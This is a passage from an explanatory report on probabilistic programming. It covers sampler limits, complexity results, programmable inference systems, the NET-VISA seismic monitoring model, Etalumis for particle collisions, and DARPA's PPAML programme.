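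Adding a parcel is nearly as difficult. If the sampler changes the last flip from no to yes, the program has to draw a third weight. The first two already account for the full 12 kg, so the third must be close to zero. Sacks with three parcels make up more than a quarter of the posterior, but from this trace a step adds a third parcel with a probability of only about 1 in 2,000, and the sampler usually removes it within a few dozen steps.

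The weights are also slow to change. If the sampler redraws the 8 kg weight, the new value has to be within about a tenth of a kilogram of the old one to be accepted, which happens about one time in 40. Getting from 8 and 4 kg to 5 and 7 kg takes many of these tiny steps in random directions, and typically on the order of 100,000 runs of the program. With a scale ten times as precise, it would take about a thousand times as long.

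Stan's sampler would handle two weights easily, because it can change both at once and move along the line where they add up to 12. A universal language can use gradients in the same way as long as the set of choices stays fixed, and Goodman recommends this for programs with many real-valued choices. But the sampler can't use gradients to decide whether to add a parcel. Going from two parcels to three adds a dimension to the space of possible weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can't move between spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

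For a single sack, the importance sampling used for the poll would do better than the trace sampler, since a hundred weighted runs give about as much information as one independent draw from the posterior. With fifty sacks in one program, importance sampling would fail, as it did with the fifty districts. The trace sampler would need about fifty times as many steps as for one sack, and each step would take about fifty times as long because the sampler reruns the whole program to change one choice.

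### Making each step cheaper

Much of this rerunning is unnecessary, because a change to one sack has no effect on the other forty-nine. *Venture* (Mansinghka, Selsam and Perov, 2014) tracks which choices affect the value or existence of others, so each step revisits only the relevant part of the trace. A full round of updates then takes time proportional to the size of the dataset, whereas earlier systems often took time proportional to its square.

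*Generating Efficient MCMC Kernels from Probabilistic Programs* (Yang, Hanrahan and Goodman, 2014) describes a compiler that speeds up Church. The compiler records the arithmetic needed to score one set of choices, translates it into C++, and identifies which part of the calculation depends on each choice. On seven models with a fixed set of unknowns, the compiled sampler was 24 to 600 times as fast as the original. The largest gain was on a standard BUGS example, a regression for the growth of 30 rats in which each rat's line can change independently of the others.

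The gains were smaller on two programs in which the set of choices can change:

| Program | Original sampler | Compiled sampler | Hand-written C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two models | 12 s | 2.1 s | 0.11 s |
| Fitting a polynomial of unknown degree | 19 s | 3.8 s | 0.37 s |

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the time spent saving and loading a trace whenever its structure changes. So the compiler came closest to the speed of expert code on models that BUGS could already largely handle, and was 10 to 19 times slower than expert code on models that needed a universal language.

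Researchers are still closing this gap. In *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026) work with a program that sorts points into an unknown number of clusters. When the sampler moves one point to another cluster, their prototype recalculates only that point's contribution, so the time per move no longer grows with the number of points. They know of no earlier PPL that achieves the best possible scaling for models of this kind.

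Even if each step takes less computation, the sampler still needs 100,000 steps to get from one plausible pair of weights to another. Reducing that number requires better proposals, and complexity theory limits how far anyone can automate the search for them.

### What the hardness results prove

The best-known results concern Bayesian networks, which are fixed graphs of random variables like those BUGS builds. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in them is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any of those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

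*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof relies on encoding a logic puzzle as a network. A program for such a puzzle might flip a coin to make each of 100 statements true or false, and then observe that a long list of logical constraints holds. The posterior contains only solutions to the puzzle, so anyone who can compute the posterior can solve the puzzle.

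In 1993 Dagum and Luby proved that approximation to a fixed accuracy is also NP-hard. Suppose a fast method could estimate the probability that the first statement is true, given the constraints, with an error of less than one half. If the statement is true in every solution, the estimate is above one half, and if it is false in every solution, the estimate is below. Rounding the estimate to "true" or "false" therefore never rules out every solution. Fixing that statement and repeating the procedure for the other 99 gives a solution, if the puzzle has one. Dagum and Luby also showed that, under standard assumptions, randomised methods can't avoid this problem, so no sampler can be fast and accurate on every model.

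These theorems describe the worst case, and the puzzle is an extreme case because its constraints allow no exceptions. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby showed that a randomised algorithm can be efficient when a network has no conditional probabilities very close to zero, at least if few of the variables are observed. Huggins concludes that near-deterministic relationships are the main source of difficulty. The sack fits this pattern, since a precise scale almost forces the weights to add up to 12.

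A further limit is that no inference algorithm can work for every program in a universal language such as Church, even with unlimited time. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1. A computer can generate the two together to any desired accuracy, but no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every computer program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

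The difficulty arises when one conditions on the exact value of a continuous quantity. Any exact value has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability, one probability divided by another, would require dividing by zero. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable in most practical settings, namely when the data are discrete, when the model supplies a computable conditional density, or when the measurement includes independent noise with a sufficiently smooth, bounded and computable density. The sack example meets the last condition because its `observe` line includes the error of the scale. The result is therefore more useful for designing a language than for explaining why inference is slow on ordinary models.

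The NP-hardness results don't explain the disappointing performance of universal languages either. They hold even for fixed graphs of yes-or-no variables, which BUGS accepts, and BUGS succeeded. Training neural networks is also hard in the worst case. Computer scientists have known since the late 1980s that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers train networks with billions of weights anyway, because the cases they meet in practice are much easier than the worst case.

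One likely reason is that engineers can choose networks that train well. They care about the predictions and rarely mind what an individual weight stands for, so they can add layers or change the architecture until training works. A modeller who wants to know how many parcels are in the sack doesn't have this freedom, because changing the model to suit the sampler may change the question. A half-trained network may also be useful, and its errors on new examples show how good it is. A sampler that has never visited a state with three parcels gives a wrong answer with no obvious sign that it is wrong.

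Researchers in the field themselves reported failures on ordinary problems. Mansinghka and colleagues wrote in 2014 that using probabilistic programs directly in real applications was often infeasible. Goodman called efficient inference the "critical obstacle" to practical use. A year after Venture's release, *Applications of Probabilistic Programming* concluded that existing systems could not handle many models even with modest amounts of data.

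### Letting the user write the sampler

The main response from within the field was programmable inference. A Venture program contains instructions for inference as well as instructions that define the model and supply the data. Mansinghka and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of being a trick coin with an unknown bias. After two heads, the instruction `[INFER (mh default one 10)]` runs ten steps of the standard sampler, which moves the probability of a trick coin towards its exact value of about 13 per cent. The user can ask for more steps, choose another algorithm, or apply different algorithms to different parts of the model.

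For the sack, a person can easily think of a better move, which is to split one parcel into two lighter ones so that the total stays the same. The user picks a parcel of weight w and a random fraction u between 0 and 1, and replaces the parcel with two that weigh uw and (1 − u)w. A reverse move merges two neighbouring parcels. If the sampler proposes splits and merges equally often, the acceptance probability for a split is

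min(1, ½ × 1/10 × w)

The ½ comes from the extra coin flip and the 1/10 from the prior density of the extra weight. The factor w accounts for rescaling u, which ranges from 0 to 1, to a weight between 0 and w. Splitting the 8 kg parcel therefore succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Repeated splits and merges redistribute weight much faster than the generic sampler does.

Whoever writes the move has to derive the factor w in the formula or use a system that can. If they leave it out, the sampler still runs, but it accepts too few splits and reports too few parcels.

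Gen, which researchers at MIT released in 2019 as a library for the Julia language, takes this approach further. Users can combine ready-made components, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for some unknowns and their own moves for others. Gen also supports sequential Monte Carlo, in which the computer runs many copies of a program side by side. After each new observation, the computer weights the copies by how well they predicted it, then duplicates the promising ones and drops the rest.

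*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a version for GPUs built on Google's JAX numerical library, and shows how much a well-designed algorithm can gain. In one test, a robot with a map of a building has to work out where it is from laser measurements of the distance to the walls. Two fairly standard versions of sequential Monte Carlo, each with 200 copies, took 51 and 135 milliseconds. A custom version, in which each copy evaluates a grid of possible positions and guesses near the best one, needed only five copies and 2.4 milliseconds, and was more accurate.

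The GPU itself also helped. Another test was to reconstruct the previous state of a board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The GPU was 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary processor on a 32 × 32 board and 17 times as fast on a 512 × 512 board. GenJAX adds little overhead. On a simple coin problem, it took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for hand-written JAX code.

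To get this speed, GenJAX gives up some of the freedom that set Church apart. JAX needs the size of every array before it compiles a program, so every loop must have a fixed number of repetitions. The sack program would not run unless the programmer set a maximum number of parcels, as in BUGS.

Programmable inference also takes expertise. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) calls flexible inference Gen's greatest strength but warns that it "can be challenging for beginners". In *Inferring Signaling Pathways with Probabilistic Programming* (2020), a team used Gen to study how proteins in a cell pass signals to one another. The team chose Gen for its expressive power and started with simple prototypes that it could improve step by step, but it had to design its own inference procedure.

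Even experts can't always rely on the components they build with. Zaiser and colleagues found that errors in how Gen reuses earlier calculations can make inference fail silently, and they give an example in which Gen produced a wrong posterior for a model with just two clusters. Their own system first translates a probabilistic program into an ordinary program that computes its density, then adds the reuse of earlier calculations, so that they could prove each stage correct separately.

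## Detecting nuclear tests and modelling particle collisions

Analysts who watch for nuclear tests receive thousands of signals every day and don't know how many events caused them. Since 2018 they have used NET-VISA, a probabilistic model of earthquakes, explosions and detector noise. In 2019 another project, Etalumis, applied probabilistic programming to particle collisions. Experts can read and challenge the assumptions in both models. Both teams had to go beyond the standard samplers of the universal languages.

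### Monitoring the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had passed certification by the end of 2025. Just over half of these are seismic.

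Software at the data centre scans each station's recording for sudden increases in vibration, which seismologists call arrivals. It measures each arrival's time, strength, direction and slowness. Slowness can be used to estimate how far the wave has travelled. A second program then works out which arrivals belong together and where the event took place. According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), this is hard because seismologists know travel times through the Earth only approximately, up to 90 per cent of arrivals are false, and there are too many possible groupings to compare them all.

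The centre's existing program, Global Association (GA), dates from the 1990s. It groups arrivals by rules of thumb and places each event where the predicted arrival times best match the observed ones. It missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of those it reported were spurious, so a large team of analysts had to correct its output. Such methods also typically ignore stations that recorded nothing, although a quiet station close to a supposed earthquake is good evidence that none occurred.

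### BLOG and unknown numbers of objects

In 2005, Russell's group at Berkeley introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a language for problems like this one. A BLOG program contains number statements, which give a probability distribution for how many objects of a type exist, and origin functions, which link each object to whatever produced it.

*Probabilistic Modeling Using BLOG* (Li, 2014) gives the example of aircraft on a radar screen. The number of aircraft has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, and each aircraft produces a blip with probability 0.9. If the screen shows three blips, the number of aircraft that the radar missed has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 × 0.1, or 0.5. There is therefore a 61 per cent probability that there are exactly three aircraft, a 30 per cent probability that there are four, and a 9 per cent probability that there are more.

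A much simplified seismic model could use the same notation:

```
#Event ~ Poisson(110);                // per day, worldwide
random Real magnitude(Event e) ~ MagnitudeLaw();
origin Event source(Arrival);
origin Station place(Arrival);
#Arrival(source=e, place=s) ~ Bernoulli(detectable(e, s));
#Arrival(place=s) ~ Poisson(falseAlarms(s));
```

The lines beginning with `#` are number statements. The probability that an event produces an arrival at a station depends on both the event and the station, and each station also produces false arrivals that have no source. A seismologist would have to supply `MagnitudeLaw`, `detectable` and `falseAlarms`. Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls NET-VISA an open universe probability model, the class of models BLOG was designed to express.

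Li describes a generic MCMC method for BLOG that requires no model-specific mathematical work. But generic inference was slow even on toy problems. In Li's demonstration, producing a million weighted samples took 641 seconds for a version of the tug-of-war model with the result of a single match, whereas a day of seismic data contains about 17,000 arrivals.

### What the seismic model contains

If x is a hypothesis about which events took place and y is the set of arrivals, NET-VISA looks for the x that maximises

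P(x) × P(y | x)

This is the prior times the likelihood, as in the poll. NET-VISA returns only the most probable explanation rather than a full posterior, so its output can be compared directly with GA's list of events.

The prior describes normal seismic activity. Events occur at an average rate of 4.6 an hour. Their locations mostly follow the historical pattern of earthquakes, but a thousandth of the probability is spread evenly over the globe, because a nuclear test can happen where there are no earthquakes. Events become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a long-established rule in seismology. Their depths are uniformly distributed down to 700 kilometres.

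The likelihood covers 14 types of seismic wave. For each type and station, one formula gives the probability of detection from the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Others predict the wave's arrival time, direction and strength. The model treats the arrival time as the value from standard tables plus a random error. Arora and colleagues found that these errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. One badly timed arrival therefore has less influence on the estimated location than it would in a least-squares fit.

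The model also describes two kinds of spurious arrival. Some are background noise, and others occur when the tail of a wave triggers the detector again. Up to half of all arrivals are these repeat triggers, which resemble the arrival before them. If the model omitted them, NET-VISA would infer false events to explain them.

Arora and colleagues estimated the parameters from two and a half months of arrivals and the analysts' list of 8,313 events. The computation took about an hour. For stations with little data, they used a hierarchical model like the one for the polled districts.

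### A search designed for one model

To decide whether to keep a proposed event, NET-VISA calculates a score. It compares the probability of the data with the event to the probability without it, in which case all the event's arrivals would be spurious. The score is the prior for the event multiplied by one factor for every combination of station and wave type:

- 1 − p, if the station did not detect the wave
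- p × f / g, if it did

Here p is the probability of detection, f is the probability density of the measurements if the event caused the arrival, and g is their density if the arrival is spurious. When a station records nothing, the score falls to a tenth if the station had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the event, but barely changes if the chance was only 5 per cent.

NET-VISA works through the data in overlapping windows of 30 minutes:

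1. It starts by treating every new arrival as spurious.
2. It takes an arrival and assumes that it is a direct wave from an event at the surface. The slowness then gives the distance, the direction gives the bearing, and the two together give a location and a time. NET-VISA tries a grid of points within 5 degrees of this location and does the same for the other arrivals. It keeps the best event and repeats the process with the arrivals that remain.
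3. It assigns each arrival to the event and wave type that best explain it, or marks it as spurious.
4. It tries 100 small random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best.
5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, it deletes any event with a score below 1 and moves the window forward.

The search is practical mainly because of the second step. A circle with a radius of 5 degrees covers only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so a sampler like Church's, which would draw the location of a new event from the prior, would nearly always choose a place that no arrivals support. This is the same difficulty as adding a third parcel to the sack. Arora and colleagues report that their search was faster and more accurate than simple MCMC methods.

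The software that runs in Vienna is custom code, not a program in BLOG or another PPL. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei et al., 2025) describes it as a physics-based probabilistic model with "a heuristic inference algorithm". NET-VISA is therefore good evidence for explicit probabilistic models, but it doesn't support the hope that a general-purpose language could solve such models automatically.

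### Missed events and false events

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data from March 2009 that they had not used to fit the model. They took the analysts' final list of 832 events as the truth.

| Magnitude | Events | Found by GA | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
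| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 96 events, some 60 per cent fewer than the about 252 that GA missed, and reported no more false events than GA. NET-VISA had a slight advantage because it could use arrivals from auxiliary stations to propose events, which GA's rules did not allow.

NET-VISA's advantage over GA was greatest where there was little evidence. Both programs found all 55 events that had detecting stations on every side. When all the detecting stations lay within the same quarter of the compass, GA found 49 per cent of events and NET-VISA found 77 per cent. In one such case, three stations recorded an event north of New Zealand, but one of them picked up a secondary wave and missed the primary wave that precedes it. GA cannot use a secondary wave alone, and it placed the event 8 degrees from the analysts' location. NET-VISA could use the wave because it allows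 for missed detections, and it placed the event 2 degrees from the analysts' location.

Some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real events that the analysts had missed. A much denser network in the continental United States recorded 132 events during the week. NET-VISA detected 14 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for the analysts. The denser network also recorded about nine in ten of the events that NET-VISA reported in that region.

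The data centre ran its own test over three months in 2012. Of the 7,898 events in its official bulletin, GA matched 5,921 and NET-VISA 6,814. But about half of the events that NET-VISA reported had no match in the bulletin, so analysts still had many to discard. The centre also tried NET-VISA on the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. NET-VISA reported 876 events and 862 of them matched, but it needed 160 processor cores to nearly keep up with the data, compared with six normally.

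### NET-VISA in service

Since January 2018 the analysts have first reviewed GA's list and then any additional events from NET-VISA. In a trial before the launch, two analysts re-examined three days of data that the centre had already reviewed. NET-VISA listed 116 additional events, of which they accepted 42. In the year from July 2018, NET-VISA found 86 per cent of the events in the official bulletin, compared with 70 per cent for GA.

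The CTBTO reports that in 2025 the states' technical working group on verification approved replacing GA's list with NET-VISA's as the analysts' starting point. The approved version of NET-VISA also handles sound waves in water and air. The earlier version relearned most of its seismic parameters every week from the previous 60 days of data. Shashkin and colleagues say the approved version's parameters come from about five to ten years of data, which they expect to make the results more consistent.

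Strong signals easily outweigh a prior based on earthquakes, although such a prior could in principle hide a nuclear test in a region with few earthquakes. An event needs a score above 0 on a logarithmic scale, and North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5, including −12.7 for its location. A faint explosion would exceed the threshold by much less, since the event near New Zealand scored only 16.

The original plan had a second stage, SIG-VISA, which would model the raw vibrations and so replace the separate detection software. SIG-VISA was still a research project in 2020.

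### Taking control of a collision simulator

Particle physicists' simulators were already close to probabilistic programs. They generate random collisions according to the laws of physics, follow the particles as they decay, and calculate what a detector would record. *Automating Bayesian Computation for Stochastic Simulators with Probabilistic Programming* (Reichelt, 2024) points out that scientific simulators often use random branching, random loops and recursion. Expressing them as probabilistic programs therefore requires a universal probabilistic programming language, and someone would have to rewrite the code in it. Sherpa, a widely used collision simulator, has nearly a million lines of C++.

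Baydin and colleagues avoided the rewriting in *Etalumis* (2019) by changing the places where Sherpa draws random numbers. At each one, Sherpa sends a separate inference program a message containing the required distribution and an address that identifies the position in the code. The inference program chooses a value, records it and sends it back, and the rest of the simulation runs as before. The addresses serve the same purpose as the names that Wingate and colleagues gave to random choices, so the inference program obtains a full trace of every run. It can also steer the simulator towards runs that produce a particular observation.

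The team tested this on the decay of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron. Physicists study tau leptons partly because Higgs bosons can decay into them. According to Rousseau (2026), simulation plays a major role in analysing these decays. It plays only a minor role when Higgs bosons decay into two photons, and those decays show up as a bump in the data. From the pattern of energy in the detector, Etalumis infers the tau's momentum and how it decayed. Across its runs, the simulator made some 25,000 different random choices.

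### Inference compilation

Importance sampling from the prior would be hopeless here, because almost no random collision resembles the one observed. Etalumis uses inference compilation, in which a neural network learns to propose better values. If x stands for all the random choices in a run and y for the simulated observation, training minimises

the average over simulated runs of −log q(x | y)

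where q is the probability that the network gives to the choices actually made. The average is lowest when q equals the posterior. Training needs no real data, since the simulator can produce as many examples as the team can afford to run.

For the sack of parcels, such a network would receive the reading of 12.0 kg as input. If the first parcel weighed 8 kg and there was a second, the network would learn to propose about 4 kg for the second, whereas the prior would propose anything from 0 to 10 kg.

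The network's proposals are approximate, so Etalumis gives each run the weight p(x, y) / q(x | y). As long as the network gives some probability to everything the posterior allows, the weighted runs converge on the correct answer, and a poor network only slows the convergence. The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis still applies, but D now measures the distance from the network's proposals to the posterior, and training can make that distance small.

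The team trained the network on Cori, a supercomputer at a US Department of Energy computing centre. They used 1,024 nodes with 32 processor cores each and reached 450 trillion operations a second. The network's posteriors agreed closely with those from MCMC. MCMC took about 115 hours and the trained network about half an hour, making it some 230 times faster.

The half hour doesn't include training, so the time saved depends on repeated use, as with BayesFlow. Comparing elapsed times can also make importance sampling look more efficient than it is, because its independent runs can be split across many machines, whereas a Markov chain has to take its steps in order. The test used simulated observations with known answers, so it could not show how the method performs when the simulator is wrong.

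### Simulation-based inference since 2019

Simulation-based inference is the general name for methods that estimate hidden quantities by comparing data with the output of a simulator. Many newer methods use neural networks but don't control the simulator's random draws. One trains a classifier on equal numbers of simulated collisions from two hypotheses, A and B. If c is the ideal classifier's probability that a given collision came from A, then

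p(collision | A) / p(collision | B) = c / (1 − c)

Physicists need this ratio to test one hypothesis against the other. They don't have to change the simulator or use a PPL, but they also don't get a trace that explains how an individual collision came about.

Physicists now use this approach on experimental data. In December 2024 the ATLAS collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, released an analysis of Higgs bosons that decay into four leptons, which used neural networks to estimate such ratios for each collision. The expected strength of the evidence for one form of Higgs production was 1.3 standard deviations, up from 0.5 in an earlier analysis of the same data. BayesFlow also belongs to this family of methods.

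Etalumis has not become standard practice. Five years later, Reichelt's thesis still described the calibration of scientific simulators as dependent on hand-tuning and "a myriad of heuristics". It also identified a problem specific to universal languages. When a program can follow different paths, the posterior probabilities of those paths are often unstable if the model is slightly wrong, which can give users misplaced confidence in one explanation.

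### Why these problems suited explicit models

Seismologists and particle physicists already agreed on much of what a model should contain. Seismic travel-time tables and Sherpa, a particle collision simulator, both existed before anyone tried to do Bayesian inference with them. Arora and colleagues could therefore take the structure of their seismic model from physics and use data only to estimate its parameters.

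Both fields had few or no real labelled examples of the events that mattered most. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only ones known since 1998, far too few to train a neural network to recognise them. NET-VISA doesn't need examples of tests, because waves from an explosion travel through the Earth just as waves from an earthquake do. In particle physics, nobody can directly observe how a particular tau lepton decayed, so labels come only from simulation.

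Errors also have serious consequences in both fields. A missed test could undermine the treaty, and a false alarm could lead to an unfounded accusation against a state. NET-VISA stores a score for each event and for every arrival assigned to it, so an analyst can check which stations support a detection and how strongly. Physicists need to know how uncertain a measurement is before they announce a discovery.

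Even with all these advantages, the NET-VISA project took a long time and required specialists. It began in 2009, but not all the analysts used it until 2018, and its list didn't win approval to replace GA's until 2025. The team needed people who understood both seismology and inference, and the CTBTO helped pay for their work.

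## DARPA's programme to help non-experts build machine learning, 2013 to 2017

Specialists took years to build NET-VISA, a single application. The US agency DARPA saw the same problem across machine learning, and in March 2013 it started Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), a programme to solve it with PPLs. Kathleen Fisher managed the programme.

In DARPA's announcement (2013), Fisher compared the aim to what high-level programming languages had done for software 50 years earlier. Programmers had written instructions for a particular machine until compilers took over that work, which allowed many more people to program. Fisher hoped PPLs would handle inference in the same way, so that people could build useful applications without being experts in both machine learning and their own field.

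The comparison is imperfect because a poor compiler usually produces a slow program that still gives the right output, whereas poor inference can produce a wrong posterior.

### Teams and challenge problems

DARPA set five objectives for PPAML:

- make model code shorter, so that it is faster to write and easier to understand
- reduce development time and cost
- make it easier to build sophisticated models that contain a lot of domain knowledge, and keep the questions separate from the underlying code
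- reduce the expertise that people need
- support integrated models across many domains and types of tool

The call for proposals covered four kinds of work, according to *DARPA releases solicitation for artificial intelligence job to advance machine learning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2013). Some teams would build the front end, in which users write models, and others would build the back end, which does the inference. A third group would do basic research in machine learning. Domain experts would supply problems, each with a clear measure of how good a solution is. DARPA also wanted debuggers, tools for checking models, and software that picks the best solver for each question.

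DARPA planned PPAML as 46 months of work in three phases. Charles River Analytics, the company where Avi Pfeffer developed Figaro, announced a contract worth over $5.7 million to extend the language with UC Berkeley and UC Irvine. Stanford's grant supported WebPPL and ran until August 2018. In 2014 the organisers of the *3rd NIPS Workshop on Probabilistic Programming* emphasised PPAML's results and noted that real applications had shown a need for research on testing and debugging.

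Galois, a software company in Portland, Oregon, ran the challenge problems and four annual summer schools. Participants in the *2016 PPAML Summer School* learned Anglican and WebPPL. *PPAML Summer School* (Westbrook, 2017) invited people to spend two weeks giving the languages' creators feedback on usability and solving their own problems with the creators' help, which few later users would have.

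### Shorter programs and richer models

DARPA lists PPAML as complete but gives no results, and no evaluation of the whole programme appears to be public. The repository *ppaml-cp5* contains a description of the fifth challenge problem and tools for it, but no scores. Most of the evidence about PPAML's results therefore comes from the teams it funded. PPAML also didn't leave behind a standard test of PPLs. In 2020 a team at Facebook that included Nimar Arora, who had led the work on NET-VISA, introduced *PPL Bench*, a benchmark for comparing PPLs on the same statistical models (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues).

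The programs were certainly short. One challenge problem was to merge tracklets, the fragments of a track that remain when a sensor repeatedly loses sight of a moving object. Pfeffer's keynote slides, *Probabilistic Programming: Past, Present, and Future* (2019), include a Figaro program of about a dozen lines for this. In the notation of the earlier examples, its core is roughly:

```
for t in earlier:
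    t.next = sample(Choice(t.candidates_after))
for t in later:
    t.previous = sample(Choice(t.candidates_before))
for t in earlier:
    require(t.next.previous == t)
```

Each tracklet picks a successor or a predecessor at random from a weighted list, and the last two lines rule out any run in which the picks disagree. Suppose tracklets A and B end before C and D begin. Judged separately, A continues as C with probability 0.7 and B continues as C with probability 0.6, while C and D are each equally likely to follow A or B. Two consistent pairings remain:

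- A–C and B–D, with a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- A–D and B–C, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The first therefore has a probability of 61 per cent. B looked more like C when judged separately, but it probably continues as D.

Pfeffer says the team would not have thought of this algorithm without probabilistic programming. PPAML met its objective of shorter code, though BUGS programs had been just as compact two decades earlier. The short program also leaves the hard part, matching the tracklets, to the solver. Twenty tracklets on each side can be paired in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

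The best public score comes from another challenge problem, in which a program must identify a user's current task from events on a computer desktop, such as opening a file or sending an email. People switch between tasks, so events from several tasks are mixed together. At each moment in the Figaro model, the user can continue the current task, return to another unfinished one or start a new one. Inference uses sequential Monte Carlo, in which each copy of the program represents one guess about the unfinished tasks.

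An outside evaluator tested the model on six kinds of task, including reviewing a document and compiling a report. It identified over 70 per cent of interleaved tasks correctly and over 80 per cent of the others. The method from PAL, the earlier DARPA programme that led to Siri, scored less than 50 per cent and could not handle interleaved tasks. This is good evidence for the objective of richer models, because the gain came from writing down an assumption about how people work. But experts in probabilistic programming wrote the model.

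### Faster inference and the move to PyTorch

There is less evidence on development time. Noah Goodman led the Stanford project and wrote its final report, *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019). One of the project's systems stored the results of function calls so that the sampler didn't have to rerun the whole program after each change. On several common models, this made each step 20 to 100 times faster. Faster steps let a researcher try more models in a day, but Goodman gives no figures for development time. Pfeffer reports that people new to Figaro quickly built a model of terrain and water for Army logistics, but he doesn't give times either.

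Some of the Stanford work helped programmers who had never heard of PPLs. The researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for faster machine code, making random changes to the instructions and scoring each version for correctness and speed. They used a related method to rewrite 13 text-handling functions for a security system inside Google's Chrome browser. The new versions were 25 per cent faster on average, and the researchers proved them correct.

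The host language mattered a great deal for the objective of integrated models. WebPPL runs in JavaScript, which was slow at the large array calculations that neural networks need. The team tried calling the Torch library from WebPPL, but the overhead of passing data between the two cancelled out the gain. It then worked with Uber's AI laboratory on Pyro, a new PPL in Python that uses PyTorch directly. According to Goodman, Pyro had almost 5,000 stars on GitHub and nearly a dozen outside contributors when he wrote the report. He calls WebPPL a leading tool for cognitive modelling and Bayesian data analysis. He also identifies data analysis as one of the most useful applications of PPLs in general, though statisticians were already doing similar work with Stan.

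Figaro also remained in use after PPAML. In *Modeling under Uncertainty*, Charles River describes a tool it built with later DARPA funding to translate engineers' system diagrams into Figaro programs.

### What users need to know when inference fails

PPAML's most ambitious objective was to reduce the expertise people need to build machine learning, and the researchers' own accounts suggest that it didn't meet this objective. Goodman's report opens and closes by saying that probabilistic programming "holds the promise" of AI for non-experts. In 2019 Pfeffer listed the barrier to entry for non-experts as one of two big issues in inference, because users had so many algorithms to choose from and configure.

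Both teams tried to automate that choice. WebPPL follows a simple decision tree, trying one method after another up to preset limits on computation. Figaro can split a program into parts and choose a method for each. In a test on medical diagnosis, it chose between variable elimination, which is exact but can take exponentially long, and belief propagation, which is fast but approximate when a model contains loops. The combination was much faster than the exact method and much more accurate than the approximate one.

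Pfeffer compares this to the way a database automatically chooses how to carry out a query. But every correct plan for a database query returns the same answer, so a bad choice only makes the query slower. Approximate inference methods can return different answers, and the user may have to judge which one to believe.

When a pollster's program predicts something implausible, the code may contain a mistake, the model may describe the electorate badly, or inference may have failed on a good model. Blackwell and colleagues point out that ordinary programmers face only the first of these problems. A pollster who blames the model when inference failed may throw away a good model. The fault may also lie in the probabilistic programming language itself. Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) report in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* that developers accepted 51 of their bug fixes for three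 such systems and their underlying libraries.

Users can test inference on simulated data. They draw hidden values from the prior, simulate a dataset from them, run inference and check whether the posterior covers the original values. Over many repetitions, 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time. If only 70 out of 100 do, something is wrong with the inference or the code. Blackwell and colleagues say that these tests can require thousands of runs. If a model takes ten minutes to fit, a thousand runs would take about a week on one machine.

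Passing this test doesn't show that the model fits the real world. To check the fit, the user can simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. If the real polls include several extreme districts and the simulated ones almost never do, the assumed spread of districts is probably wrong. PyMC supports such checks, but Blackwell and colleagues think these checks "only begin to address" the problem.

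Once users have found the cause, they still have to fix it, which can require knowing how the sampler moves, as with Stan's divergences.

Users can also get the model itself wrong, for reasons unrelated to software. Blackwell and colleagues give the example of two coins, at least one of which has come up tails. Many people put the chance that the other is heads at 50 per cent, but it is 67 per cent, because three of the four equally likely outcomes include tails and two of those three also include heads. A PPL will give the correct answer if the user conditions on "at least one tails", but if the user conditions on "the first coin is tails", it will return 50 per cent with no warning that this is a different question.

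Better tools can help people understand a model. In 2016 Gorinova and colleagues tested an editor for Infer.NET that showed a live diagram of the model and the distribution of each variable beside the code. People with little experience of probabilistic modelling were faster and more confident at debugging and describing programs than with a conventional editor. They also described the programs more in terms of how the variables depended on each other. But a plot of a distribution looks just as convincing when the algorithm has got the distribution wrong.

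Many non-experts already use part of probabilistic programming in spreadsheets, where they fill cells with random numbers and recalculate to see a range of outcomes. Blackwell and colleagues cite a conjecture that up to ten times as many people do this as use mainstream probabilistic programming languages. These spreadsheets only calculate outcomes from assumptions. They don't condition on data, so their users never face failed inference.

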